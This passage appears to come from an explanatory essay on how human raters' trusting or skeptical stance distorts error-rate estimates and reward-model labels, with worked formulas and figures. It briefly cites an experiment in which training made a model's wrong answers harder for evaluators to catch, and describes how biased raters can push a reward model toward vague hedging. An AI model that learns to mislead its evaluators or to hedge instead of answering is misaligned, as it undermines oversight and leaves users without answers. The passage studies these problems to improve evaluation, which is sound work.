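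None of these experiments compared language models trained on labels from differently instructed raters. A company could run that test by randomly assigning each rater neutral instructions, a general warning or a list of flaws to check, and having all the raters judge the same answers. It could then train one model on each group's labels and compare how often the models make errors and how often they hedge when they could have answered.

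### Correcting an error rate for stance

A company that tests its raters on planted errors and on answers known to be sound can use the results to correct its estimate of how often the model is wrong. If p is the true error rate, raters will reject

share rejected = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Solving for p gives

true error rate = (share rejected − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

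Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the opening example, the trusting reviewer rejects 11.0% of the batch, with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, so the corrected error rate is (11.0 − 6.7) / (50 − 6.7), or 10%. The skeptic rejects 54.3%, with a hit rate of 93.3% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, so the corrected rate is (54.3 − 50) / (93.3 − 50), which is also 10%. Both estimates are correct, although the skeptic rejects about five times as many outputs.

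The corrected figure would be uncertain even if the company knew both reviewers' rates exactly. A sample of 1,000 outputs would give a rough 95% interval of 5.5% to 14.5% for the truster and 3% to 17% for the skeptic. A small mistake about the false-alarm rate would also change the estimate. If the company believed the truster's rate was 8.7% instead of 6.7%, it would estimate an error rate of about 6%. It therefore needs to include many sound answers in the test as well as planted errors.

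The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the model's own, and they can go out of date. In the first of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, training the model cut evaluators' hit rate on wrong answers from 59% to 35%. If the false-alarm rate is 10% and the trained model is wrong 10% of the time, a company still using the old hit rate would estimate an error rate of 5%. Companies should therefore collect new errors from each version of the model and measure their raters again.

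The correction can't repair individual training labels, because it doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. An output has a 45% chance of being flawed if the trusting reviewer rejects it, and a 17% chance if the skeptic does. A company could train the reward model on these probabilities instead of treating every rejection as correct, but sound and flawed outputs rejected by the same reviewer would still get the same label.

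A reward model can average out some of these mistakes if it has enough data and raters make them equally often on every kind of answer. That condition fails when raters are more suspicious of confident answers. Suppose 5% of confident answers and 10% of vague ones are flawed, and raters judge the confident answers like the skeptic and the vague ones like the truster. They would reject 52% of the confident answers and 11% of the vague ones, and the reward model would learn to favor vague answers even though they are flawed twice as often.

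Measuring hits and false alarms separately for confident and vague answers would reveal this bias and correct both error rates. But correcting an individual answer's label still requires checking that answer against better evidence.
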